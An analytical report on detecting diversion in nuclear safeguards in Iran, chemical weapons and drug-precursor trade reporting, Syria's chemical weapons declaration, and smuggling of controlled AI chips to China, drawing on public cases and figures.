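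An early deadline for declaring a nuclear plant still helps after its construction site has been found. Under the original rule, a state that the IAEA asks about a suspicious tunnel can answer that the plant is years from receiving uranium and need not be declared yet. Under the modified rule, a photograph of the tunnel is evidence of a breach if the state has decided to build a nuclear plant there without declaring it. The IAEA had satellite images of construction at Fordow from before 2007, which also gave it grounds to question when Iran said it had decided to build the plant.

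Iran returned to the modified rule in January 2016 and abandoned it again on 23 February 2021. Since then it has publicly announced plans for several reactors without sending the IAEA early design information. On 12 June 2025 it declared a third underground enrichment project, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but Israel attacked Iran that morning and the agency cancelled the visit. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) reports that 17 months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The agency also had no design information for the plant.

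### Continuous monitoring under the 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, took effect in January 2016. It capped enrichment at 3.67% and allowed the IAEA to monitor parts of the programme that ordinary safeguards do not cover.

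Inspectors could go to Natanz every day. Instruments on the pipes continuously measured the enrichment of the gas, and electronic seals signalled tampering without an inspector having to visit. The agency also tracked uranium from the mills onwards and monitored the workshops that made centrifuge rotors. Nuclear material accounting does not normally cover rotors, because they contain no uranium. But if inspectors know how many rotors a country has made and where each one is, the country cannot easily equip a secret plant with machines from its declared workshops.

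Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, said in 2018 that his inspectors spent 3,000 days a year in Iran and had fitted about 2,000 seals. Those days made up more than a fifth of the agency's time in the field worldwide. The IAEA later put the cost of monitoring the nuclear deal and applying the Additional Protocol in Iran at €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from voluntary contributions.

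Daily visits keep the delay in detecting diversion short even if each visit is quite likely to miss it. If a visit has only a 10% chance of noticing a change, the mean delay for a change that starts at a random time is 9.5 days. But inspectors who overlook a hidden pipe on Monday may overlook it again on Tuesday, so the continuous measurements and seals were probably more valuable than the number of visits alone would imply.

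### The procurement channel

The deal also created a procurement channel for Iran's legal purchases of sensitive goods. Before a company could sell Iran an item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, its government had to apply to the United Nations Security Council, naming the end-user and the intended use. A working group of the deal's parties reviewed the application, and the Council then approved or refused it. The applying government also had to obtain the right to check where the item was and how Iran was using it.

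The exporting government had ten days after the sale to notify the Council and the IAEA, whereas under the Additional Protocol the agency may wait 151 days to learn of an export. The channel also covered dual-use goods, so a filament winding machine of the kind Iraq bought would have needed approval.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the resolution that made these terms binding on all states, including those that had not signed the deal. Investigators normally have to work out whether a dual-use machine in a factory has a peaceful purpose. Under the channel, they could instead compare its serial number and seller with the approved sales, because a controlled machine that Iran had bought without approval was a breach whatever its purpose.

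The channel could detect an approved item that went missing after delivery, but smugglers would not apply for approval, so it produced no record of a purchase through a front company in a third country. Such a purchase came to light only if somebody found the item or intercepted the shipment. Legal trade through the channel was also small. The Security Council received only a few dozen applications in the early years, and many companies avoided Iran after the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. With so few sales, there was little chance that one of the ten-day reports would reveal a diversion, and there is no well-known case in which one did.

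The channel ended when the international sanctions relief ended. Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking the deal and triggered the return of older Security Council resolutions, which took effect again on 28 September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Russia and China do not accept that this step was legal. Governments that do accept it must now block most of the purchases that the channel would have recorded.

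### Two findings at Fordow in early 2023

After the United States withdrew, Iran gradually exceeded the deal's limits. In February 2021 it also ended the extra monitoring. Some cameras kept recording for more than a year, but Iran did not give the IAEA the footage. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the cameras. Ordinary safeguards continued at the declared enrichment plants.

Iran began enriching uranium to 60% at Fordow in November 2022, using two linked cascades, or groups of centrifuges. On 21 January 2023, inspectors arrived unannounced and found that Iran had connected the cascades in a substantially different way from the one it had declared. Iran should have told the agency before making the change. The undeclared arrangement had been in place for about two months at most.

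The next day inspectors took dust samples where operators collect the enriched gas. The laboratory found particles enriched to 83.7%, close to the roughly 90% that weapon designers prefer. Iran said that enrichment levels might have fluctuated unintentionally when it started production in November or when staff replaced a feed cylinder. The IAEA reported the result to its board at the end of February, about five weeks after taking the sample. By May the agency had concluded that the available information was not inconsistent with Iran's explanation and had no further questions for the time being.

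A routine accounting report would have been very unlikely to reveal either problem. Reports record how much uranium a plant contains in each category, and a brief rise in enrichment can leave a few particles without producing a measurable quantity of 84% material. Reports are even less likely to reveal a change in piping, because an operator can reconnect two cascades without moving any uranium across the boundary of the material balance area.

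The inspectors could recognise the altered pipes as a breach only because Iran had earlier declared how it would run these two cascades. An enrichment plant can legitimately run its cascades separately or together. The particles also stood out because Iran had declared that it was producing uranium enriched to as much as 60%.

Neither finding proved diversion. Iran might have been testing how quickly it could reach weapon-grade uranium, or its operators might have briefly lost control of the process while changing the equipment. The unannounced visit mattered in either case, because with notice Iran could have restored the declared connections before inspectors arrived, although removing every particle would have been harder.

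### What stopped in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had not explained nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections at once and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

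Iran still owed reports, including the special report that its safeguards agreement requires "without delay" when an unusual event may have caused a loss of nuclear material. In September it agreed in Cairo to send this report "at the earliest possible time". Inspectors meanwhile returned to the Bushehr power station and, in the autumn, to some undamaged sites. On 19 November Rafael Grossi, the current director general, told the board that Iran had admitted inspectors to almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, but that he was still waiting for the special report (IAEA, 2025). The next day the board demanded detailed information about the enriched uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

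The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. By June, Bushehr was the only facility for which Iran was providing information or access. The table draws on the IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

| Information or access | When it stopped | What the IAEA cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to centrifuge workshops | February 2021 | How many centrifuges Iran has, and whether it is making more |
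| Additional Protocol declarations and access | February 2021 | Whether Iran has undeclared nuclear material or activities |
| Accounting reports and visits for the bombed plants | June 2025 | How much enriched uranium remains, in what form and where |
| Reports and visits for undamaged plants other than Bushehr | June 2025; some visits in late 2025, none in the period covered by the June 2026 report | Whether the declared material is still there |

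The most important missing figure is the current stock of uranium enriched up to 60%. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency calculated the other 8 kg from Iran's information and the plants' past operation. At 60%, the whole stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The unverified 8 kg is only a fifth of one, so the June estimate is reliable, but what has happened to the uranium since then is uncertain.

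Iran may have moved some of its uranium before the attacks. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* notes that, as the attacks began, Iran told the agency it had "already adopted special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials and promised to explain them later. Moving uranium away from a likely target is not diversion if Iran keeps it for peaceful use and reports where it is, but a government that was diverting uranium could give the same reason for moving it.

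In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images did not show what the vehicles carried. The agency asked to inspect the relevant parts of the complex, and Iran answered that the complex had come under illegal attack. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium remains at one site, as The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reported in September 2026. If the figure is close to 200 kg, the other 240 kg still contains enough uranium-235 for more than five significant quantities.

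Iran argues that it cannot apply normal safeguards while under threat. In February 2026 it wrote to the IAEA that doing so was "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and would conflict with its essential security. The practical argument is serious, because buried cylinders are dangerous to reach and a report locating surviving uranium could help an attacker choose a target. The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but insists that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. The danger does not explain why Iran has withheld reports on undamaged plants whose locations are already known.

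### Why a new list or a visit is not enough

After measuring a uranium cylinder, inspectors track it through seals, cameras and reports on each movement. They call this unbroken record continuity of knowledge. It lets them say that a cylinder is the same one they measured a year ago, and that nobody has opened it or taken it elsewhere since.

The IAEA lost this continuity for the declared uranium at the bombed plants in June 2025. It had already lost track of Iran's centrifuges after February 2021. The two losses make each other worse because, without a reliable count of centrifuges, the agency cannot set a firm upper limit on how much uranium a hidden plant might have enriched since the attacks.

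If Iran now declared that it had recovered 300 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% and that the other 140.9 kg lay under collapsed buildings, it would be committing itself to specific quantities and locations, but inspectors would have no independent evidence of either. The buried uranium would contain about 85 kg of uranium-235, which is more than three significant quantities.

If Iran let inspectors into the tunnels without sending a declaration, and they measured 300 kg, they would know exactly what was there that day, but not whether Iran had a second store, whether it had enriched some of the uranium further, or how much the bombs had scattered.

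If Iran did both, inspectors could confirm the 300 kg and put new seals on it. From this new baseline, they could detect a removal as they did before the attacks. For the 140.9 kg, the agency would still depend on Iran's account of the missing months. Operators at Tokai were able to investigate the plutonium shortfalls by cleaning equipment and sampling waste, but an investigation in Iran would first require digging out the halls.

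To narrow the gap, inspectors would need operating and transport records from before and after the attacks, cylinder serial numbers, samples from the rubble and interviews with the staff who moved the material. They would also need to account for the centrifuges Iran has made since 2021 and visit places where it might have installed them. South Africa provided that kind of help. Without such help from Iran, inspectors might verify every kilogram they are shown and still be unable to rule out a hidden stock large enough for a weapon.

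Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) also points to a diplomatic problem. Governments negotiating with Iran now have to rely on their own intelligence estimates and have no agreed facts to start from. Intelligence services may be right about a particular tunnel, as they were about Fordow, but Iran has no reason to accept their figures as a basis for negotiation.

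In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. The vote was based on a finding about the older undeclared sites, not about the uranium that inspectors have been unable to see since the attacks. On that uranium, Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* quotes the agency's November report, in which the agency says it is "not able to conclude" that Iran has diverted no declared material. This is weaker than an accusation of diversion, since the agency would have to say the same even if all the uranium were still untouched under the rubble.

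By then, the agency had missed its one-month timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium by more than sixteen months. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Grossi proposed "incremental steps" towards the return of inspectors, and that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the board's meeting on 19 November. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September, but Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% has never been part of the station's fuel, so even a perfect inspection there cannot establish where the stock is.

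## Chemicals: matching what exporters and importers report

Iran imported uranium from China in 1991, and neither country reported it. For chemicals, governments have tried to prevent such unreported trade with two treaties that involve both the exporting and the importing state. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, both states report their trade after the end of the year. Under the United Nations drug-trafficking convention of 1988, the exporter's government can warn the importer's government before a shipment leaves.

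### Three schedules and a yearly declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, monitors an industry that uses the raw materials of nerve and mustard gas to make flame retardants, ink and cosmetics. The convention lists chemicals in three schedules, and the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains that the rules are stricter for chemicals that pose a greater risk.

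Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 includes raw materials for these weapons, such as the ink solvent thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Inspectors also visit thousands of plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, because some could switch to making weapons.

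The trade thresholds in the table come from the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022), and the plant and inspection figures come from its annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025). The last column is the number of plants divided by the number of inspections.

| Type of chemical | Yearly trade that a state must declare | Plants open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average time between visits |
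|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Every transfer | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | More than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | More than 30 tonnes | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other organic chemicals | None | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

Companies report their trade to a national authority. The authority adds up the figures for each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical and each partner country, and sends the totals to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. The OPCW may not learn of a shipment made on 1 January until almost 15 months later. If trade is spread evenly over the year, the average delay is about nine months. In 2024 only 76 of the 102 states that sent a declaration met the deadline.

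Inspections alone would take even longer to detect diversion in most of the industry. Inspectors choose the plants in the last two rows partly at random, so even if every visit were certain to expose a diversion, it would continue for more than 30 years on average before being detected. Inspectors found little suspicious in the 200 industry inspections in 2024. They recorded no "uncertainties", raised issues for further attention at 11 plants and asked for fuller declarations at 108. They took samples for analysis on only six visits.

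### Seven out of ten do not match

Since both states declare their yearly totals, the OPCW can compare them. In the declarations for 2023 it counted 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals between member states. A "transfer" here is in effect a year's trade in one chemical between two countries. Half were too small for the comparison. Of the remaining 807, 567, or 70%, did not match, and 89 states were involved.

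The OPCW counts a mismatch only if the exporter's and importer's figures differ by more than the declaration threshold, so a 29-tonne difference for a Schedule 3 chemical does not prompt a letter. Even with this allowance, most comparisons show a mismatch.

Most of the explanations for mismatches in the OPCW's guidance are mundane. Someone may enter tonnes instead of kilograms, or give the quantity in litres. "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in countries that use the comma as a decimal mark, and fifteen hundred in others. A cargo that ships before New Year and arrives after it produces a mismatch in both years. An exporter may name the country where the cargo changed ships instead of its destination, or a government may not know what passed through its own free port.

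Mixtures can also cause mismatches. In one example from the guidance, a state exports 58 tonnes of a mixture that has its own registry number and declares it under that number. The importing state declares the two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. Both declarations are accurate, but comparing them produces three mismatches for one legitimate sale.

National rules also differ. States need not declare a mixture that contains 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical, but some set a lower limit and therefore report sales that their partners leave out. Some states require every company to report, while others exempt companies with little trade. Suppose three firms in one country each export 0.9 tonnes of a chemical with a one-tonne declaration threshold. If each firm applies the threshold to itself, their country declares nothing, while a country that buys all of it and adds up the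 purchases declares 2.7 tonnes.

A government that collects its figures carefully can therefore have more mismatches than one that doesn't. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025), Britain applies no minimum when it collects these figures. This makes the British totals more complete but less likely to match those of a partner that exempts small traders.

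### Attempts to reduce the mismatches

According to the WTO, the convention's member states agreed in 2008 on what "import" and "export" mean in a declaration because they had no common understanding of the terms. Countries that a cargo only passes through should now be left out of the figures. The OPCW (2017) reviewed states' explanations for the 2015 mismatches and found that the most common cause was governments applying such decisions differently.

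The OPCW has since introduced a standard reply form on which a government selects the cause of a mismatch from a list and corrects its figures. It also added advice on mismatches to its *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022). In November 2024, officials from 128 states met in The Hague and discussed how best to resolve them (OPCW, 2025).

None of this has noticeably changed the mismatch rate. In 2019, 581 of 817 transfers (71%) did not match, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022). A form helps governments explain a mismatch afterwards, but it does not standardize how 89 governments collect their data. The published counts do not show how many mismatches governments later resolved.

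Schedule 1 chemicals show that matching can work. Member states declared 29 transfers for 2023, and both the sender and the recipient reported 28 of them. These transfers are easier to track because they are few and small. The rules also differ, because both governments must notify the OPCW of each transfer 30 days in advance. They are therefore describing the same shipment and can compare their notices before it leaves. US rules archived in 2009 required exporters to tell BIS at least 45 days ahead, which left the government about two weeks to prepare its own notice.

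### What a mismatch is worth as a warning

Suppose that one of the 807 transfers conceals a diversion, and that this transfer is among the 567 mismatches. An investigator who picks a mismatch at random has a 1 in 567 chance of finding it, compared with 1 in 807 when picking from all the transfers. Matching therefore makes the investigator only about 1.4 times as likely to find the diversion.

If honest trade produced mismatches as rarely as Schedule 1 transfers do, there would be about 28 false alarms, and a mismatch chosen at random would have about a 1 in 29 chance of being a diversion. Investigators could then look into every case. In practice, they would improve their chances of finding a diversion by starting with large gaps in the more dangerous chemicals instead of choosing at random. But a diverter can keep the gap small or give an ordinary excuse for it.

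If a government blames a mismatch on a December shipment, the explanation is relatively easy to test, because the missing quantity has to appear in its figures for the following year. A government can also answer that it has checked its data and found no error, which the form calls "not identified". If both governments give this answer, the mismatch remains unresolved, and the yearly totals don't show which company or consignment to investigate. Totals can even hide a diversion completely. If one importer conceals 40 tonnes and a clerk overstates another firm's imports by the same amount, the national figures match.

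The OPCW's annual account of the mismatches includes no diversion exposed by matching, and there seems to be no public case of one. This is weak evidence that matching has never exposed one, because the data are so confidential that the OPCW asks governments not to name the other country even in an e-mail about a mismatch. But if matching regularly exposed serious diversions, at least one would probably have led to a public dispute by now.

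Exports to countries outside the convention also cannot be matched, because those countries send the OPCW no import figures. For 2023, seven member states declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three such countries.

### Notice before a drug precursor leaves

Drug traffickers make methamphetamine from ephedrine, a decongestant, and turn morphine into heroin with acetic anhydride, which factories use to make plastics and aspirin. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a United Nations body in Vienna, monitors the trade in such precursors under the 1988 convention. An importing country can ask for notice of planned exports to its territory, and since 2006 governments have exchanged these notices through a system called PEN Online.

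If a firm in country A wants to ship 500 kg of ephedrine to a drug company in country B, A's authority enters the names of both firms, the quantity and the expected date and place of arrival. B's authority sees the notice at once and can check whether the importer exists, has a licence and ordered the ephedrine. It can also compare the quantity with B's estimate of its legitimate annual needs. If something is wrong, B objects and A holds the shipment while the two sides investigate. If the authorities withhold it permanently, INCB calls it a "stopped shipment".

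In March 2025, authorities used the system to prevent the diversion of three tonnes of 1-boc-4-piperidone, a precursor of the opioid fentanyl, according to an INCB press release published by United Nations in Ukraine. The chemical had come under international control only on 3 December 2024, and before then the exporting country would have had no duty to send a notice about the shipment.

This resembles matching export and import reports, but B's authority does not have to wait for a second set of records, because it compares A's notice with what it already knows about its own companies. A forged import permit may satisfy the exporter, but the office that supposedly issued it can recognise the forgery.

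According to an INCB presentation, the system covered nearly 28,000 shipments in 2024 and has carried about 500,000 notices since it began. UN News (2026) reports more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025. The receiving authorities have opened only 85% of the notices. If that share also held in 2025, about 5,000 shipments left without the receiving authorities having read the notice.

A shipment can be diverted even when somebody reads the export notice. The INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025) describes the suspected diversion of a tonne of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine being shipped from Europe to Africa, although the exporter's government had announced the shipment through PEN Online. Officials sometimes check quantities against estimates that are more than ten years old. The INCB also warns governments to be careful about the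 amounts that companies claim to need, since an inflated estimate makes an excessive order look normal.

INCB's definition of stopped shipments includes those that authorities withhold for administrative reasons, so not every stopped shipment is a foiled diversion, and this system has false alarms too. They take less work to resolve than the OPCW's mismatches because each one concerns a particular shipment between two named firms, and the goods and papers are still in one place.

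Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW can receive the figures for a January shipment more than a year later, and the recipient could have used up the chemical long before then. Notice before export lets the authorities act while the chemical is still in the exporter's warehouse. INCB has a similar problem when it asks for information after the event. By the deadline of 30 June 2024, only 81 of the 191 states in the drug convention had sent their yearly report on seizures and diversion methods for 2023.

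### The move to chemicals that are on no list

Traffickers have responded by using other chemicals. In the year to November 2024, governments told each other about more than 500 incidents involving precursors or equipment. These incidents involved 147 substances, only 18 of them under international control.

Many of the others are "designer precursors", which chemists make to avoid the controls and then convert into a listed chemical. INCB reports seizures of almost 56 tonnes of one such family, used for amphetamine and methamphetamine, and almost 45 tonnes of another, used for ecstasy. Seizures of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine totalled just over 15 tonnes. Seizures depend partly on how hard the police look, so these figures don't measure market share, but they suggest that listed chemicals are no longer the main source for these drugs.

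The control lists are slow to catch up with new chemicals. In March 2024 governments voted to add 16 designer precursors and two fentanyl precursors, and the decision took effect about eight and a half months later. Listing the 16 designer precursors gives police and customs officers a reason to seize them, but it will produce hardly any notices because these chemicals have no known legitimate use and no regular trade. The newly listed chemicals will not have their own international customs codes until 2028, so customs statistics will not help before then.

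INCB also runs PEN Online Light, a voluntary version of the system for unlisted chemicals. In 2024, 42 governments used it, compared with 145 that regularly used the main system. Sixty-six importing governments received notices through it. PEN Online Light can catch an unlisted chemical with ordinary industrial uses, but only if the exporting government takes part and the seller describes the goods truthfully.

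The shift probably reflects success in curbing large-scale diversion from legal trade, because traffickers would have little reason to pay for custom chemistry if they could still easily divert ordinary ephedrine. But the supply of methamphetamine no longer depends on that trade, so stopping a shipment of ephedrine now limits drug production less than it once did.

### Syria's declaration and its twenty amendments

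Both systems assume that most governments want to find diversion. Syria was a test of how useful a declaration is when the government itself is hiding weapons. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying poison gas killed more than 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that September to avert American air strikes and declared its chemical weapons programme.

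Other countries removed the declared chemicals from Syria in 2014 and destroyed them, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria eventually declared. But inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration. From 2014, a special OPCW team raised 26 issues with the Syrian government and had resolved only seven by the end of 2024.

Under this questioning, Syria amended its declaration 20 times. It added a production facility, four research centres, work on six chemical agents it had not mentioned and a substantial amount of munitions. Each amendment confirmed that the declaration had been incomplete, without assuring inspectors that it was now complete. In November 2018, inspectors detected a chemical from the family that includes the raw materials of sarin at a research centre in Barzah. Six years later, Syria had still not given them a satisfactory explanation.

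Matching trade reports could not have filled the gaps in Syria's declaration. Syria had built up its programme before it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, when it sent the OPCW no import figures, and the yearly totals cover only trade, so they would not show stored weapons. The OPCW had the right to inspect the Barzah site and one other research centre twice a year, but a government can keep weapons elsewhere in the territory it controls. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare everything it still had. Syria did not comply, and the member states suspended some of its rights in 2021.

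Inspectors learned much more after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme, in addition to the 26 Syria had declared. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and interviewed former weapons experts. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents.

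That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, as the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) also reported. The news site Arab48 (2026) quotes Syria's new representatives at the OPCW, who counted 54 bombs of the type Assad's forces used at Latamneh in 2017 and 25 munitions like those fired at Ghouta in 2013. In August, OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) and the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

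Inspectors and experts compared the declaration with samples, documents and interviews, which gave the OPCW reason to doubt it within about a year. The OPCW needed more than twelve years to find these weapons, and did so because a new government opened the sites and, by its own count, handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

Even this government has not been able to account for everything. It had told the OPCW about a location near Aleppo with 75 undeclared cylinders, but the cylinders disappeared before anyone had sealed them or established what they contained. The army opened an investigation.

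## AI chip smuggling: how cases came to light and what inspections missed

No treaty requires governments to declare their AI chips or to let inspectors count them. The United States controls chip exports under its own law. Most of the public evidence of diversion comes from criminal cases, journalists and a few researchers.

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The main test is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800. The newer H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The US government has adjusted the controls several times, for example by restricting the weaker H20 in April 2025 and relaxing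 the rules for some chips later that year.

Buyers in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand have generally not needed a licence, so smugglers send chips there first. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. The first export can therefore be lawful on paper, and the diversion happens in the second shipment, between two foreign companies.

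### Estimates of the volume

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. That median is more than eleven times the figure they used in 2023, when they gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

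The newer estimate comes from a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known cases. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s. The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may offer the same stock, or stock they don't have, and chips already running in a data centre aren't listed.

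Smuggled chips provided an estimated 1% to 40% of the AI training computing power that China acquired in 2024, with a median estimate of 10%. This range is too wide to show whether smuggling was a minor problem or a serious failure of export controls.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Taiwan in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer contrasted his claim with a New York Times report of vendors openly selling H100s in Shenzhen and a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Press reports based on anonymous traders can be wrong, but defendants in two US cases have since pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Huang's claim is no longer tenable, although the guilty pleas reveal little about the total scale of the smuggling.

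The cases described below that involve China and Nvidia chips add up to roughly 70,000 chips over several years, about half the median estimate for 2024 alone. This figure is based on the price of the 2,400-chip order, about $50,000 per chip including the server. Even that total assumes that every allegation is true and that no server appears in two cases. Either the estimate is too high or most smuggling has not led to a public case.

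### Where the first sign came from

The table gives the first sign of each diversion where it is public. "Not public" means that the authorities have not said how they became suspicious. In those cases, the date of exposure is only the latest possible date of discovery, because investigators may have known for months before making an arrest.

| Case | Quantity | Orders or shipments | Public exposure | First sign |
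|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore servers | Over $390 million | Bought in 2024 | Early 2025 | Anonymous tip |
| Indian company to Russia | Nearly 9,000 chips, $300 million | Six months in 2024 | October 2024 | Customs records, read by journalists |
| TSMC dies in Huawei chips | Over two million dies, according to officials | Until 2024 | October 2024 | Product teardown |
| Orders through Thailand | 750 servers, $170 million; sale not completed | Ordered October 2023 | March 2026 | Suppliers' checks in early 2024 |
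| ALX Solutions, California | Over 200 H100s and other chips | October 2022 to July 2025 | August 2025 | Not public |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | At least $160 million, including attempts | October 2024 to May 2025 | December 2025 | Not public |
| Florida front company | 400 A100s; police stopped two more exports | October 2024 to January 2025 | November 2025 | Not public |
| Super Micro servers (one guilty plea) | About $2.5 billion bought | 2024 and 2025 | March 2026 | Not public |

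US prosecutors brought another case in early October 2026, charging a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

In Singapore, the police acted on an anonymous tip. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that no foreign government had asked for the investigation, Fortune (2025) reported. The accused allegedly told two American server makers, Dell and Super Micro, that they would not pass the servers on to unauthorised parties, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*. The buyers' statements therefore concealed the diversion until the police received the tip. If the tip came just before the charges, it came about two to fourteen months after the purchases.

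The Information reported in December 2024 that Nvidia had asked both server makers to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. Companies in the supply chain were evidently worried before the arrests, but no public document links those audits to the Singapore case.

### What trade records can show

Bloomberg found in customs records that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent nearly 9,000 AI chips to Russia over six months. Journalists could see the mismatch between the company and its exports because the records named the exporter and described the goods accurately.

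National totals are much harder to interpret. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in one financial year, but its government said only about 1% of the chips physically arrived there. Even a gap this large can arise without diversion, when companies pay through a Singapore office for chips they install elsewhere.

The ALX Solutions case shows how records of individual shipments can add to the evidence of diversion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China*, the company sent at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The forwarders never paid for the goods, and the money came instead from companies in Hong Kong and China. Freifeld reports for Reuters that ALX bought over 200 H100s from Super Micro between August 2023 and July 2024 and declared end users in Singapore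 and Japan.

There were three separate records: the end users named to the seller, the recipients in the export papers, and the payments. Even the export papers alone gave a reason to ask where the chips were going, because a freight forwarder doesn't run a data centre. The papers helped build the case, but whether they started it is not public. If they did, detection was slow, because the arrests came almost three years after the alleged exports began in October 2022.

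Export papers are much less useful if they misdescribe the goods. In the Operation Gatekeeper case, a Houston businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling. Prosecutors say that others in the network relabelled chips in American warehouses and described them as generic computer parts (the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*). An official searching export filings for AI chips would not have found those shipments. Payment records, however, showed more than $50 million arriving from China.

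The Florida case involved a front company, Janford Realtor, that never took part in a property deal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Law enforcement stopped the third and fourth exports, which involved ten supercomputers and 50 H200 chips. Investigators must therefore have known of the scheme before the last attempt, but probably not early enough to stop the first 400 chips.

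### Suppliers who looked behind the certificate

Suppliers' checks worked fastest in the case involving Thailand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring* describes an order placed in October 2023 in the name of a Thai company for 750 servers, 600 of which contained a controlled chip. The man who placed the order signed a certificate that the servers were not destined for China and paid over $20 million in January 2024.

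That month he asked the seller to include two associates in an e-mail discussion of its compliance review. The seller noticed that one associate's company was based in China and that nobody from the Thai company was among the recipients. In February the chipmaker tried to verify the Thai end user but could not. The sale fell through about four months after the order. A second order that April, for 500 servers in the name of another Thai company, also failed.

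The sale would have gone through on the signed certificate alone. The companies became suspicious because they compared the certificate with facts that the buyer had not prepared. They checked before shipment, as importing governments do with drug precursors, so the servers never left. Prosecutors brought charges more than two years later, but the delay affected only the punishment.

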